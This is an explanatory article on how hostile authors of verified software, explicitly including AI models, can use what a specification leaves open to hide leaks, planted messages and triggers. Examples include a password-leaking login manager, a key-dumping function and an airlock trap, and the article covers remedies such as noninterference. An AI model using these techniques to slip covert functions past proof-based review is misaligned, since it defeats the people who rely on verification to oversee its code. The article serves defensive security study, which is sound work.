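# Covert functions hidden in what a software specification leaves open

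## What a specification leaves open, and how the gap can be used

A specification precisely states which program behaviours are acceptable. It usually consists of a precondition, which restricts the inputs a caller may supply, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each of those inputs. Most specifications allow many different programs, and whoever writes the code picks one. The choice usually doesn't matter, but a hostile author (a person, company or AI model that writes the program with a hidden purpose) can use it to leak data or add a hidden switch to activate later, and still supply a valid proof that the program meets its specification.

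Such proofs come from formal verification. In Dafny, a programming language built for this purpose, the developer writes the precondition and postcondition in logic next to the code. An automatic prover then checks that the code satisfies them, as *DafnyCert* (2026) describes. The proof covers every input the precondition permits, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried.

Refinement is the step from a specification to a compliant program. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) describes a specification as a family of possible implementations and refinement as choosing one. In the B method, an industrial technique the paper uses for many of its examples, a program refines a specification if no user can show the program behaving in a way the specification forbids.

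*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) gives the integer square root as an example of a specification that allows only one output for each input. Given a natural number n, the program must return a natural number r such that r² ≤ n < (r+1)². For n = 10 the answer is 3, because 9 ≤ 10 < 16. To see that no second answer can exist, suppose r and a larger number s both qualified. Then r+1 ≤ s, so (r+1)² ≤ s² ≤ n, which contradicts n < (r+1)². The programmer may count up from zero or repeatedly halve an interval, and the output is the same. The paper's general test is that, for every input that meets the precondition, any two outputs that satisfy the specification must be equal. It also requires a proof that some output exists, since no program can satisfy a contradictory specification.

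Because a set has no order, the instruction "return the members of this set as a list, each exactly once" allows the list to be in any order. For the set {Ann, Bob, Cem}, six lists are correct. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2026), a course text, calls such a specification underdetermined. It distinguishes this from randomness, since the program may well return the same list every time, in an order the programmer fixed when writing it.

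### Where the freedom sits

A specification can leave open what a function does with inputs outside its precondition. Jaeger and Hardin specify a function that returns the first element of a list, which makes no sense for an empty list. They write it in two ways in the proof assistant Coq. One version requires a proof that the list is not empty, and the other leaves the result for an empty list unspecified. Coq discards the logical parts when it extracts an executable program, so both versions can end up as the same code, which returns the first element of a non-empty list and, for an empty one, any secret value the programmer wants to leak. In a fully verified system, the proof rules out calls with an empty list, but unverified code can still make them. The same freedom extends to side effects. Jaeger and Hardin's file system specifies a read operation only for files that exist, and a compliant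 version responds to a missing file by creating a new one, filled with confidential data and readable only by a user the programmer invented.

The list of set members illustrates a different source of freedom, where the specification permits several outputs for a legitimate input. In a shorter, standard example, a program that must "choose v from the natural numbers" may set v to h, where h is a secret natural number. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits Jacob with showing in 1989 that a correct refinement need not preserve the security properties of its specification. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) starts from a secret boolean x and a specification that prints true or false at random, independently of x. A program that prints x still complies, because the proof checks only that each output is permitted, not what the choice depended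 on.

Internal data representation is less visible. Jaeger and Hardin specify a system that stores numbers and reports the largest, with a set of all the stored numbers as its state. The program keeps only the largest so far, which is a valid refinement and saves memory. The same freedom lets a programmer represent true and false by natural numbers, odd for true and even for false. Both 0 and 2 then stand for false, but in their example a function returns false when given 0 and true when given 2. The extra values do not appear in the specification, and the programmer can use them to store information that alters results.

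A specification also leaves open whatever it doesn't mention, chiefly running time and memory use. Refinement normally considers only a program's inputs and outputs, so any two correct sorting algorithms count as equivalent however long they take. This freedom remains even when the specification allows only one output for each input. Henniger and colleagues, who forbid ambiguous outputs, concede that a model writing the code would still control the code's performance, which matters for timing-sensitive cryptography and for code made deliberately slow on certain inputs.

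### Why specifications leave it open

Almost all of this freedom has a legitimate reason. The main one, according to MIT's text, is that a program's author can speed it up, tidy it or repair it without disrupting anyone who relies on it, as long as it stays within its specification. Preconditions also save work. Searching a sorted list by repeated halving is fast, but checking first that the list is sorted would take longer than the search, so the specification makes the caller responsible for that. More generally, Leanpub notes that a weak specification sometimes permits a much more efficient program.

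Closing the gap also takes effort. Leino (2020) devotes a whole technical note, *Iterating over a Collection*, to turning a collection into a list in Dafny with a proof, and most of the work goes into getting a set's elements into a predictable order. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete formal specification of an application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Jaeger and Hardin likewise think it generally unreasonable to try to formalise a complete system. Because gaps are normal, a hostile author does not have to justify a strange ordering or an odd internal representation.

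### Three hidden uses

A run-time leak reveals secrets that the program handles when it runs. The program's author does not need to know the secrets in advance, but must be able to see the output later and know how the program's choices depend on the secret. For example, a login manager proved to meet its specification can still reveal a password through the order in which it lists accounts. The list is then a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it.

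A planted message is one that the programmer chooses in advance and writes into the program. Hiding a message in ordinary-looking output is called steganography. *Permutation Encoding for Text Steganography* (Montañez, 2021) gives the example of a gang boss in prison whose letters the guards read. One letter ranks his fifteen favourite gangster films. Every film is real and well regarded, but their order encodes "bury him". A program can hide a message the same way in any list whose order its specification leaves open.

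A latent trigger is an input or condition, known to the author, that switches on hidden behaviour. Idaho State University lists older names for two kinds: a trap door, such as a universal password that opens every file on a system, and a logic bomb, which does damage when some event occurs, such as the date reaching Friday the 13th. Jaeger and Hardin build a latent trigger into an airlock whose specification includes the rule that both doors must never be open together. In the B method, such a rule must hold before and after each operation but may fail during it. Their malicious version opens the first door and then, if a condition called "attack" holds, opens the second, waits, and locks it again before the operation ends. This is a valid refinement because the rule holds again by the end of the operation.

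The distinction matters because a defence against one use may not work against another. Noninterference requires that changing secret inputs makes no difference to what an observer can see, and it is aimed at the run-time leak. A planted message meets this requirement because the same list appears whatever the secrets are. So does a trigger that responds only to public input and releases nothing secret. Forcing every list into alphabetical order would stop both a leak and a message in the ordering, but the airlock would still open. An author can also combine the uses. In the first-element function above, the empty list is a trigger for a leak.

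### How much a free choice can carry

The capacity of a free choice is the number of bits it can carry. If an author can choose among N equally usable outputs, and the receiver can tell them apart, one output carries at most log₂ N bits. A list of n accounts can be arranged in n! orders (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), because there are n candidates for the first place, n−1 for the second, and so on.

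| Accounts | Possible orders | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 15.3 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| 15 | 1,307,674,368,000 | 40.3 |

Montañez calculates that ten items can carry roughly four characters from an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. The same arithmetic explains why the gang boss wanted fifteen films. "Bury him" is eight characters long, counting the space, and needs about 38 bits. Fourteen films would carry only 36.3 bits.

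Sender and receiver agree on a baseline order, say alphabetical (Ann, Bob, Cem), and the sender turns the message into a number. To send the number 4 with these three accounts, the sender divides it by 2! and gets 2, remainder 0. The account at position 2 (counting from 0), Cem, goes first. The remainder leaves the other two in baseline order, giving Cem, Ann, Bob. The receiver finds Cem at position 2 in the baseline, multiplies 2 by 2!, and recovers 4. If the two keep the baseline order secret, it serves as a key. Montañez decodes the message "hello" against a wrong baseline and gets "cbhwdc".

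A program can hide more data by combining several separate choices. *A Novel Approach of Pseudorandomly sorted list-based Steganography* (2017) reorders each column of an eight-row, five-column table independently, which hides 15 whole bits per column and 75 bits in all. A program can also spread data over repeated calls if it can vary its choice from one call to the next. A run-time leak through the order of ten accounts could export a 256-bit cryptographic key in twelve calls, while a leak through a single yes-or-no choice would take 256 calls.

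These capacities are upper limits. If a later program sorts the list before anyone outside sees it, the ordering carries no information. Capacity is also a poor measure of a latent trigger, because a single bit, such as whether the second door opens, may be enough to cause the harm.

### Honest bugs, broken checkers and wrong specifications

An honest bug differs from a planted function in origin. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* summarises a scheme by Landwehr and colleagues that divides security flaws into inadvertent and intentional ones, and the intentional ones into malicious insertions and unintended results of deliberate design features. Honest bugs in verified software also tend to be outside the verified code. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts an attack on a compression library that AI agents had written and proved in Lean, a proof assistant.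 Over 105 million automated trials found no memory faults in the verified code, but they found one fault in a file parser that nobody had verified and another in the Lean runtime, which every Lean proof assumes is correct. A hostile author who exploits a choice the specification leaves open does not need such a fault, because the hidden function can be in the verified code itself.

A flaw in the proof checker can make a proof worthless. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a bug in its kernel, the core program that checks proofs, and fixed another six days later. Either bug could let a malicious program get a proof of a false statement accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault outside the kernel, in a function for slicing strings, that produced a nonsensical proof with the usual check marks beside it. Patches fix such faults, but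 they don't stop a covert function that stays within the behaviour the specification permits, because the proof is then correct and even a perfect checker would accept it.

A specification that leaves something open is harder to distinguish from a wrong one, which fails to express what its author meant. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. This specification is a mistake, and an extra clause repairs it once somebody notices. The customer who asked for the members of a set in any order made no mistake, and does not mind which order comes back. *DafnyCert* calls a specification weak whenever two verified programs can return different outputs for the same valid input. This definition covers both cases, and a hostile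 author can exploit either.

Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo advise programmers of security-relevant software to read the words "and nothing else" into every specification. That rules out a program that lists files and then posts the list on a public website. It helps less with the set, whose elements have to come out in some order. The customer would want to forbid an order that depends on the password, but nobody can tell from a single list whether its order does.

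## A proved login manager that gives away the password

Jaeger and Hardin built a login manager that returns a list of accounts in an order that depends on the administrator's password. The program has a valid proof that it meets its specification. They imagine a malicious developer who delivers a machine-checked proof along with the program, and they construct several such traps, each a few lines long.

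The scenario matters because people rely on such proofs when they certify products. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, require formal methods at their highest levels, partly to make an independent evaluator's work easier. CLEARSY's *Common Criteria standard* (2026) describes the formal models that the engineering company develops for microelectronics firms seeking this certification. Jaeger and Hardin point out that proofs are expected to reduce the need for code review and testing, which are the other ways to catch a trap. They deliberately keep their examples simple and warn that real ones are hard to detect. Jaeger (2008) nonetheless maintains, in *Remarques relatives à l’emploi des méthodes formelles (déductives) en sécurité des systèmes*, a longer French version of the paper, that even the least effective formal method is better than an informal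 approach.

The examples use the B method and Coq. In the B method, a developer describes a system as a "machine" with variables, operations and an invariant (a rule the variables must satisfy), then refines it into code step by step. Software generates the statements to be proved at each step. In Coq, people write programs and proofs in one language, then extract an executable program.

### Calls outside the precondition

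The function that returns the first element of a list returns a secret key when the list is empty. In the version that doesn't require proof that the list is non-empty, the developer has to choose a result for this case, because every Coq function returns a result for every input. Any natural number is allowed, and Coq's natural numbers have no upper limit, so one call can return a key of any length. Jaeger notes that the function can do no damage beyond the value it returns, because a Coq function has no stored state to alter.

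The file system example is worse because B operations have stored state. Its variables hold the existing files, their contents, the users' access rights and a count of the files. The invariant requires the count to equal the number of files. For a file that exists, the read operation returns the contents to a user who has the right to read them, and a fixed null content to anyone else. As specified, this read does not change the state. The malicious version does the same for existing files, but when the file is missing it creates the secret file described earlier.

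It does not add the new file to the count, so the file is practically invisible to any part of the system that relies on the count. This breaks the invariant, but the proof still succeeds, because B requires an operation to preserve the invariant only when the operation's precondition holds. B does not require a return value in this case either, but Jaeger and Hardin suggest that the developer return the null content anyway to disguise the code better, so that a caller gets the same answer as a user without permission.

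To trigger either trap, somebody has to make a call that the proof rules out, for example from unverified code. Jaeger also mentions hardware faults, accidental or deliberate, which may corrupt a value. Another program may change the stored files through the operating system, bypassing the verified code.

The authors' remedy is a total specification, which defines the behaviour in every case. In B, the developer replaces the precondition with an ordinary IF test. If the test fails and the specification gives no alternative, B requires the operation to do nothing, whereas a failed precondition permits any behaviour. With this change, a program that creates a file when asked to read a missing one no longer complies. The list function needs a stated result for the empty list, such as zero.

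The remedy works for these two examples, but it requires a check on every call. For some operations, such as searching a sorted list, that check is too slow.

A specification can also cover every input in the formal model but leave some uncovered in the running system. Compilers usually discard types, which separate one sort of data from another, just as they discard preconditions. Jaeger and Hardin describe a known attack on PKCS#11, an interface to cryptographic hardware. The device stores numbered keys and is meant never to show them to its user. It can encrypt and decrypt messages, and it can export a key in encrypted form for another device to import. If a formal model gives encrypted messages and encrypted keys different types, one can prove that no sequence of calls reveals a key. But the device cannot tell them apart, because both are strings of bits. A user can therefore export key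 K encrypted under key W, submit the result as a message to decrypt with W, and receive K in readable form. The attack works without a hostile author, but a hostile author could exploit the same gap between the model and the device.

### An airlock that is unsafe only between steps

The airlock's specification has no precondition to violate. It allows each door to open only if the other is locked, and otherwise requires the operation to do nothing. A total specification like this therefore does not prevent the trap described earlier, which opens both doors in the middle of an operation. In Jaeger's version, the airlock is on a submarine and both doors can stay open for several seconds. The developer can make the triggering condition as complicated as needed to keep it from holding during tests.

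B lets an invariant fail during an operation, and a reader who doesn't know this will take a proved invariant to mean that the two doors are never open together. B allows this because refinement has to ignore intermediate states to some extent. Otherwise, it would accept only programs that work in exactly the same way as the specification. Coq similarly treats the square of 3 and 9 as equal, regardless of the computation between them.

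Intermediate states matter when something outside the program can observe or be affected by them. For example, water can enter through a door that is open for three seconds. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* describes the same problem in software, where refinement can hide intermediate steps that components running in parallel may see. Some formal methods can also enforce an invariant during an operation, but as Jaeger notes, the developer must then decide how finely to divide time, or which instructions count as indivisible.

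### One bit per call, or the whole password at once

The login manager keeps a set of accounts, a password for each account and the identity of the logged-in user. The specification protects the passwords only by implication, because no operation returns one and only the login operation is specified as depending on them. The accounts operation returns the accounts to a logged-in user, and an empty list if nobody is logged in. B does not let a later refinement change the type of an output, so the specification already has to describe a list. For a logged-in user, it accepts any list that contains each account exactly once, in any order.

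During refinement, the developer adds a variable called guess and controls its value. The malicious program compares the administrator's password, treated as a number, with guess. If the password is lower, the program returns the accounts in ascending order. Otherwise, it returns them in descending order. Either order meets the specification.

Each call answers one yes-or-no question, so the attacker can halve the range of possible passwords every time. Suppose the password is 11 and the attacker knows only that it lies between 0 and 15:

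| Call | Guess | Order returned | Passwords still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | descending | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 12 | ascending | 8 to 11 |
| 3 | 10 | descending | 10 to 11 |
| 4 | 11 | descending | 11 |

Sixteen possibilities take four calls. A 40-bit password has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values and takes 40 calls. Trying passwords at the login prompt would take about 550 billion attempts on average.

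The attack needs at least two accounts, because a list of one is the same in either order. The machine starts with only the administrator's account, so at first it leaks nothing. The attacker also has to be logged in, though any account will do. The program could adjust the guess itself after each call, so the guess need not be changed from outside. It would use the same halving rule as the attacker, since both have the result of the last comparison.

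If the developer can order the accounts freely, one call is enough to reveal a 40-bit password. Fifteen accounts have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, slightly more than the number of 40-bit passwords, so each password can have its own order. Fourteen accounts have only about 87 billion orders and would need two calls. Fifteen accounts are also enough for any password of eight lower-case letters, of which there are about 209 billion.

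The faster leak is not necessarily better for the attacker. Its scrambled list may prompt somebody to ask how the program chose the order, while the slow leak's ascending or descending list looks like a display setting. But the slow leak can reverse the list between calls even though no account has changed. The faster leak, which needs only one call, returns the same order until the password or the set of accounts changes.

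Ordinary protections for the password don't prevent this leak. Jaeger and Hardin assume that a trusted operating system keeps the passwords in private memory, but the login manager has to read them and can still leak them. Developers often protect confidential data with a monitor, a component that checks each request for access. A monitor doesn't stop this leak because the attacker requests only a list of accounts, which any logged-in user may see. They add that a poorly specified monitor could itself leak secrets in this way.

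### A key sent one answer at a time

An even smaller specification can allow a leak. Jaeger and Hardin specify a machine with no variables and a single operation, which returns either true or false. Of the two obvious programs, one always returns true and the other always returns false. The malicious program adds a variable called dump, which starts equal to a private key. On each call it returns true if dump is even and false if it is odd, then halves dump and discards the remainder.

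The program therefore outputs the key in binary, last digit first, with true for 0 and false for 1. If the key is 13, or 1101 in binary, dump takes the values 13, 6, 3 and 1, and the answers are false, true, false, false. The receiver writes down 1, 0, 1, 1 and reverses the order to get 1101. If the key was randomly generated, the answers would look random to somebody who doesn't know the scheme, and the specification permits random answers.

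The authors' Coq example hides information in the way a program represents data. The specification asks for a type with two distinct values, true and false, a relation that determines when two elements of the type count as equal, and a function from the type to itself. It does not require the type to have only two elements, as long as each counts as equal to true or to false. In the malicious version, where even numbers stand for false and odd ones for true, the function behaves differently depending on which numbers represent the two values:

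| Numbers used for false and true | Result for false | Result for true | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | false | false | always false |
| 2 and 3 | true | true | always true |
| 4 and 5 | false | true | returns its input |
| 6 and 7 | true | false | reverses its input |

These are the only four functions that take a truth value and return one, and a single verified program can act as any of them. A user who sees only true and false cannot tell which one will run, because the instruction is in the part of the number that the specification leaves open.

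An extra clause would stop this behaviour by requiring that inputs that count as equal give results that count as equal. Even with this clause, the results could still store a secret. A function that returns its input plus twice a secret number satisfies the clause, because adding an even number doesn't change whether a value counts as true or false. Anyone who can read the raw number, for example in a memory dump, can then recover the secret.

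### The refinement paradox

Researchers call this the refinement paradox. Refinement preserves what the specification requires of each run, but it may not preserve secrecy. The login manager's specification permits every order whatever the password is, so an observer who knows only the specification can't infer anything about the password from the order. The developer then picks one order for some passwords and another for the rest. Each run still meets the specification, and only an observer who knows how the order depends on the password can learn about the password from it.

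The earlier instruction to choose any natural number for v permits leaks of different sizes. The computer scientist Carroll Morgan points out that a program can set v to the secret h, which reveals h completely, or to the remainder of h divided by 2, which reveals only whether h is odd or even.

According to Mantel (2001), most standard forms of refinement preserve safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens), but in general they do not preserve restrictions on the flow of information. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, still describes refining such restrictions as an old and difficult task.

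Jaeger and Hardin think "paradox" may be too strong a word, and they are right that there is no contradiction. Refinement compares what programs return, whereas confidentiality restricts how a program arrives at its result, so there is no reason to expect one to guarantee the other. The practical danger is that a customer reads a specification in which no operation returns a password, receives a proof that the program meets it, and concludes that the passwords are safe.

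### Allowing only one answer

Making the login manager's specification total does not help, because it already defines what happens whether or not somebody is logged in. One alternative is a complete specification, which allows only one output for each input. For the accounts operation, requiring ascending order would be enough, because the order could then carry no hidden information.

Jaeger and Hardin nevertheless call this an impractical and indirect way to ensure confidentiality, and give three drawbacks. First, a B specification can require a sorted list, but it cannot require a specification to be complete because, as Jaeger explains, that would be a statement about every possible refinement. A customer who wants completeness has to check it some other way.

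The paper's next objection is that completeness is generally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can decide for every specification whether it is complete. But a person may still be able to prove that a particular specification is complete, as with the integer square root.

Finally, completeness can disappear when a developer changes how the program represents its data. An operation that returns the set of accounts has only one correct answer, but if a later refinement step turns the set into a list, the developer can choose the order of the accounts. B prevents this for inputs and outputs by fixing their types, but other methods allow it. This drawback seems the most useful to a hostile developer, because the freedom appears after the customer has approved the specification.

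An incomplete specification can also easily seem complete. Jaeger demonstrates this by trying to specify the natural numbers with a zero, a successor function that gives the next number, and an equality relation. His first attempt allows a relation in which nothing equals anything, not even itself. He fixes that, but the specification still allows extra values besides the natural numbers. He then requires every value to be zero or the successor of some value, but the specification still allows an extra value that is its own successor.

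He thinks it is rarely desirable to remove all freedom at the specification stage. His checklist has evaluators check whether the specification is complete or, if it isn't, whether somebody has identified and justified the remaining freedom. This check would at least draw attention to the order of the accounts. But an evaluator who wasn't thinking about leaks might accept "any order will do" as a justification, because it is reasonable from the user's point of view.

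### Fixing what the answer depends on

The other remedy leaves the order open but restricts what it can depend on. The specification introduces a fixed function that turns any set of accounts into a list, and requires the operation to return that function's result for the current set. The developer still chooses the function, but it has to be the same on every call, and its only input is the set of accounts. Two runs with the same accounts must therefore return identical lists, even if the passwords differ. This stops both the 40-call leak and the one-call leak.

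Restricting which variables the function can depend on does not stop a planted message, because the developer can choose a function that puts a particular set of accounts in an order with a meaning agreed in advance. Jaeger also mentions that constants are difficult to restrict in the same way. The function cannot depend on a password that changes while the system runs, because that password is a variable, but a secret key built into the program as a constant could still influence it.

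Even for the password, the remedy covers only the final result. Jaeger and Hardin give a valid refinement that returns the correct list but leaks the password in two other ways. The program first writes an encoded copy of the administrator's password to the output variable. It then waits 10 units of time if the password is lower than the guess and 20 otherwise, and finally replaces this copy with the correct list. An attacker who can read the variable before the replacement gets the whole password in one call. One who can only measure the delay learns one bit per call, so a 40-bit password again takes 40 calls. With 16 delays that the attacker could tell apart, each call would reveal four bits and ten calls would be enough. Requiring a sorted list would not stop either leak.

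Jaeger considers banning any mention of the password from the code of the accounts operation. That would rule out the programs above, but a determined developer could have the login operation, which has to read the password, copy it into a new variable with an innocent name for the accounts operation to read. An effective ban has to follow the information through every copy and calculation. Even then, a function's running time can depend on an input that its result doesn't depend on. Jaeger gives the example of a function that takes two inputs and returns the first. In many programming languages, the program computes both inputs before calling the function, so the running time depends on the second input too. If computing the second never finishes, the function never returns.

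He also suggests requiring directly that the result of the accounts operation stay the same if any other password replaces the real one. This is the idea behind noninterference, which Jaeger and Hardin recommend alongside dependency analysis and ordinary code review. The requirement leaves the developer free to choose any order that does not depend on the password. To rule out the delay as well, running time must count as part of the result. Jaeger warns that some of these approaches may need tools that B does not provide, because the requirement compares the operation's behavior with two different passwords.

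## Noninterference: comparing two runs to rule out the leak

Noninterference requires the login manager to return the same lists in any two runs that begin with the same accounts, logged-in user and guess, and in which users issue the same commands. This must hold even if the passwords differ. The guess counts as public because the attacker knows it.

Jaeger and Hardin's malicious program, which returns the accounts in ascending or descending order, breaks this condition. Suppose the accounts are Ann and Bob and the guess is 8. The program returns Ann then Bob if the administrator's password is 3, but Bob then Ann if it is 11. The public inputs are the same in both runs, so the password must have caused the change in order.

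Neither run looks wrong by itself. An honest program that always sorts in ascending order would also return "Ann, Bob", and one that always sorts in descending order would return "Bob, Ann". Even a long run with many calls could come from an honest program, because the programmer could have fixed that sequence of orders in advance. So even if the password is recorded with each run, a rule that checks the inputs and outputs of one run at a time must either accept every run of the malicious program or reject some honest program.

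A tester could run the program twice with different passwords and compare the lists. If passwords range from 0 to 15 and the guess is 8, a random pair exposes the simple version about half the time. The developer can reduce those odds by making the order depend on the password only under a rare condition. With 40-bit passwords there are about 6 × 10²³ pairs to try, and a proof has to cover them all.

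### Deleting commands, or changing secrets

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the idea in a slightly different form. It models a system as a machine that starts in a fixed state, takes commands from users and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting the first group's commands never changes what the second group sees. In symbols, w is a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it, p_G(w) is the same sequence without the commands of group G, and wᵤ is what user u sees after w. Group G does not interfere with group G′ when wᵤ = p_G(w)ᵤ for every w and every user u in G′.

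Suppose the administrator changes the password from 3 to 11 and Bob then asks for the accounts. Without the administrator's command, the password would still be 3 and Bob would see a different list, so the administrator interferes with Bob. The definition applies to groups of users, so it also covers users who pool what they have seen.

The deletion test misses leaks of a secret that is in the machine from the start. Jaeger and Hardin's true-or-false machine holds a private key in its initial state and leaks it one answer at a time. No user issues a secret command, so the test has nothing to delete and the machine passes. Comparing two runs that start with different keys detects the leak. The two-run form is therefore safer against a hostile author.

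### Trace properties and hyperproperties

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops the general theory. A trace is the sequence of states a system goes through in one run. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to the set. A ban on writing to the network after reading a file is a trace property, because one offending trace is enough to show that a system violates it.

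A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces. Since a system is itself a set of traces, a hyperproperty amounts to a collection of acceptable systems. One example is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. Whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how many fast ones there are. Noninterference is also a hyperproperty, as is every other information-flow policy examined in Clarkson and Schneider's "Hyperproperties". The paper does not prove this for all such policies because researchers have never agreed on a formal definition of the class.

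A safety property forbids a bad event that becomes visible after finitely many steps and cannot be undone by any later step. For a safety hyperproperty, the evidence of the bad event is a finite set of finite traces. If two traces are always enough, it is a 2-safety hyperproperty. The runs with passwords 3 and 11 are such a pair for the login manager. Some policies need more than two traces. If a system splits a secret into five shares and each run outputs at most one, it takes five runs to show that the system outputs all of them.

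### Proving it with two copies of the program

Most verification tools prove statements about single runs. Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk (2004), in *Secure information flow by self composition*, get round this by joining the program to a copy of itself. The copy has the same code, but every variable has a new name, usually marked with a prime. One run of the combined program then contains two runs of the original, and an ordinary assertion at the end can compare them. For the login manager, with a user logged in, the combined program is:

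```
assume A = A' and guess = guess'
if p < guess   then out  := sort(A)   else out  := reverse(sort(A))
if p' < guess' then out' := sort(A')  else out' := reverse(sort(A'))
assert out = out'
```

Here A is the set of accounts, p is the administrator's password and out is the list returned. The first line makes no assumption about p and p′, so the prover has to consider every pair of passwords. If both are below the guess, the prover must show that sort(A) = sort(A′), which follows from A = A′. If neither is below the guess, the two reversed lists are equal for the same reason. But if p is below the guess and p′ is not, the prover must show that sort(A) = reverse(sort(A)). This is false whenever there are two or more accounts, so the proof fails.

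For a program that always sorts, we only need to prove that sort(A) = sort(A′), which is immediate. The same proof works for any fixed function of the accounts, so the developer can still choose the order.

With repeated calls, the prover also needs a rule that the accounts, the logged-in user, and every other variable that can influence a list are equal in both copies between calls. Each operation has to preserve this rule. This check also detects a password copied into an innocently named variable, because the rule would have to include that variable and the login operation would break the rule when it stored a different password in each copy.

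A two-copy proof that assumes a precondition does not compare calls that violate it, so it would miss the secret that Jaeger and Hardin's first-element function returns for an empty list. If unverified code can make such calls, the proof must cover them too.

Clarkson and Schneider extend the method to any number of copies. They prove that a system satisfies a k-safety hyperproperty exactly when k copies running side by side satisfy a corresponding ordinary safety property.

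Many developers instead use a type system, which takes less work. It labels each variable public or secret and rejects code that lets a secret value reach a public variable. Barthe and colleagues point out that this also rejects harmless programs, such as one that assigns the secret to the output and then overwrites it with 0. Self-composition accepts that program because the final output is 0 in both copies. However, a self-composition proof may need human help, since no algorithm can settle every case, and proofs about parts of a program don't obviously combine into a proof about the whole. Whether the rejected program is harmless also depends on whether an observer can read the output before it is overwritten, as with Jaeger and Hardin's leak through an output variable that the program later overwrites.

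### What noninterference means for a specification

A specification permits many runs that no single program would produce, so it is less clear what noninterference should mean for it. With the accounts Ann and Bob, a guess of 8 and two possible passwords, the login manager's specification permits four runs:

| Password | List returned | Specification | Always ascending | Malicious program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
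| 3 | Ann, Bob | permitted | occurs | occurs |
| 3 | Bob, Ann | permitted | never | never |
| 11 | Ann, Bob | permitted | occurs | never |
| 11 | Bob, Ann | permitted | never | occurs |

The strict form, observational determinism, requires that if two runs look the same to an observer at the start, they continue to look the same. The specification fails because it permits both lists from the same start. It would fail even if no password existed, as would any other specification that doesn't fix a visible order.

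The possibilistic form requires that any visible output remain possible whatever the secret is. In Clarkson and Schneider's version, generalized noninterference, for any two runs there must be a third that combines the secret inputs of one with everything public in the other. The specification passes this test because all four combinations are present. The malicious program fails because it has a run with password 11 and a run that shows "Ann, Bob", but no run with both.

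The malicious program is nevertheless a valid refinement, since it only removes runs. If a customer verifies that the specification satisfies the possibilistic form, that result is true but does not carry over to the program. The strict form carries over, because removing runs from a set with no offending pair cannot create one. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every safety hyperproperty survives this kind of refinement, and that possibilistic policies are never safety hyperproperties. A finite set of runs cannot refute the possibilistic form, because the missing run may exist elsewhere in the system. For the same reason, the simple two-copy proof cannot be used for it.

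The result covers refinement that removes runs and leaves the observer's view unchanged. If a later step lets the observer see something new, such as a delay, the program needs a new proof.

The possibilistic form has another weakness, which doesn't involve refinement. Suppose the program compares the password with the guess and, 99 times in 100, returns the list in the order that signals the true answer. Otherwise it returns the opposite order. Both orders remain possible for every password, so the program passes, but an attacker can infer whether the guess was right by repeating the call a few times and taking the majority result.

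### Roscoe's case for determinism

Bill Roscoe argued for the strict form in *CSP and determinism in security modelling* (1996). CSP is a notation for describing interacting processes. Roscoe's test hides the activity of High, the user with secrets, and checks whether the behavior that remains for Low, the ordinary user, is deterministic.

Lowe (2004) reports that Roscoe distinguished two threats. In one, Low is a spy who tries to find out what High is doing. In the other, which McIver and Morgan recount in *A probabilistic approach to information hiding*, High is a mole who passes information to Low in an agreed code. Definitions that compare only sequences of actions can catch the spy but miss the mole. The mole can use any choice the system leaves open, because somebody may be able to control it. McIver and Morgan quote Roscoe's remark that it would take "a high order of sophistry" to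 call a process secure if it may behave insecurely.

Roscoe's argument seems right for the developer of the login manager, who is in the mole's position. The specification permits the sorted-or-reversed program, so nobody should call the specification secure against the developer who will implement it.

McIver and Morgan reach a similar conclusion by measuring how much a specification could leak. They take the worst case over everything the observer might already know about the secret and every way of making the open choices. When an instruction lets the programmer choose any public value from a set, the worst case is the number of bits in the secret or in the choice, whichever is smaller. For a 40-bit password and fifteen accounts that can be put in any order, that is all 40 bits. They count an operation as secure only if its worst case is zero.

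The objections to determinism are practical. Clarkson and Schneider note that a scheduler, which decides when each part of a system runs, may vary its decisions for reasons unrelated to any secret, and that designers use open choices to stand for probabilities they don't know. *Checking noninterference in Timed CSP* (Roscoe and Huang, 2013) found the determinism test unworkable in a version of CSP that includes time, where many processes have no deterministic refinement. According to McIver and Morgan, Lowe's alternative is a model that separates the choices High can control from those it cannot.

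McIver and Morgan also point out that refinement can remove an open choice but must preserve probabilities, so only a fair coin flip refines a fair coin flip. If the specification required a uniformly random order of accounts, a program that always returned ascending order would not comply, and neither would the malicious one. The customer would then have to check the source of the randomness.

For most programs, the customer can keep the flexibility more simply by leaving the order open in the specification and separately requiring the delivered program to pass the strict test. The developer must then provide two proofs instead of one.

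### Writing the condition for a model checker

A model checker is a tool that automatically examines every run of a finite system. Its requirements are often in linear-time temporal logic (LTL), which can state that something holds at every step of a run, or eventually holds, but only about one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced HyperLTL, which adds the phrases "for every run" and "there exists a run" and lets one formula mention several runs at once. The strict condition becomes:

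∀π ∀π′. □(inputs of π = inputs of π′) → □(outputs of π = outputs of π′)

Here π and π′ stand for runs, □ means "at every step", and the inputs and outputs are the public ones. The possibilistic condition begins with ∀π₁ ∀π₂ ∃π₃ because it requires a third run to exist for every pair of runs.

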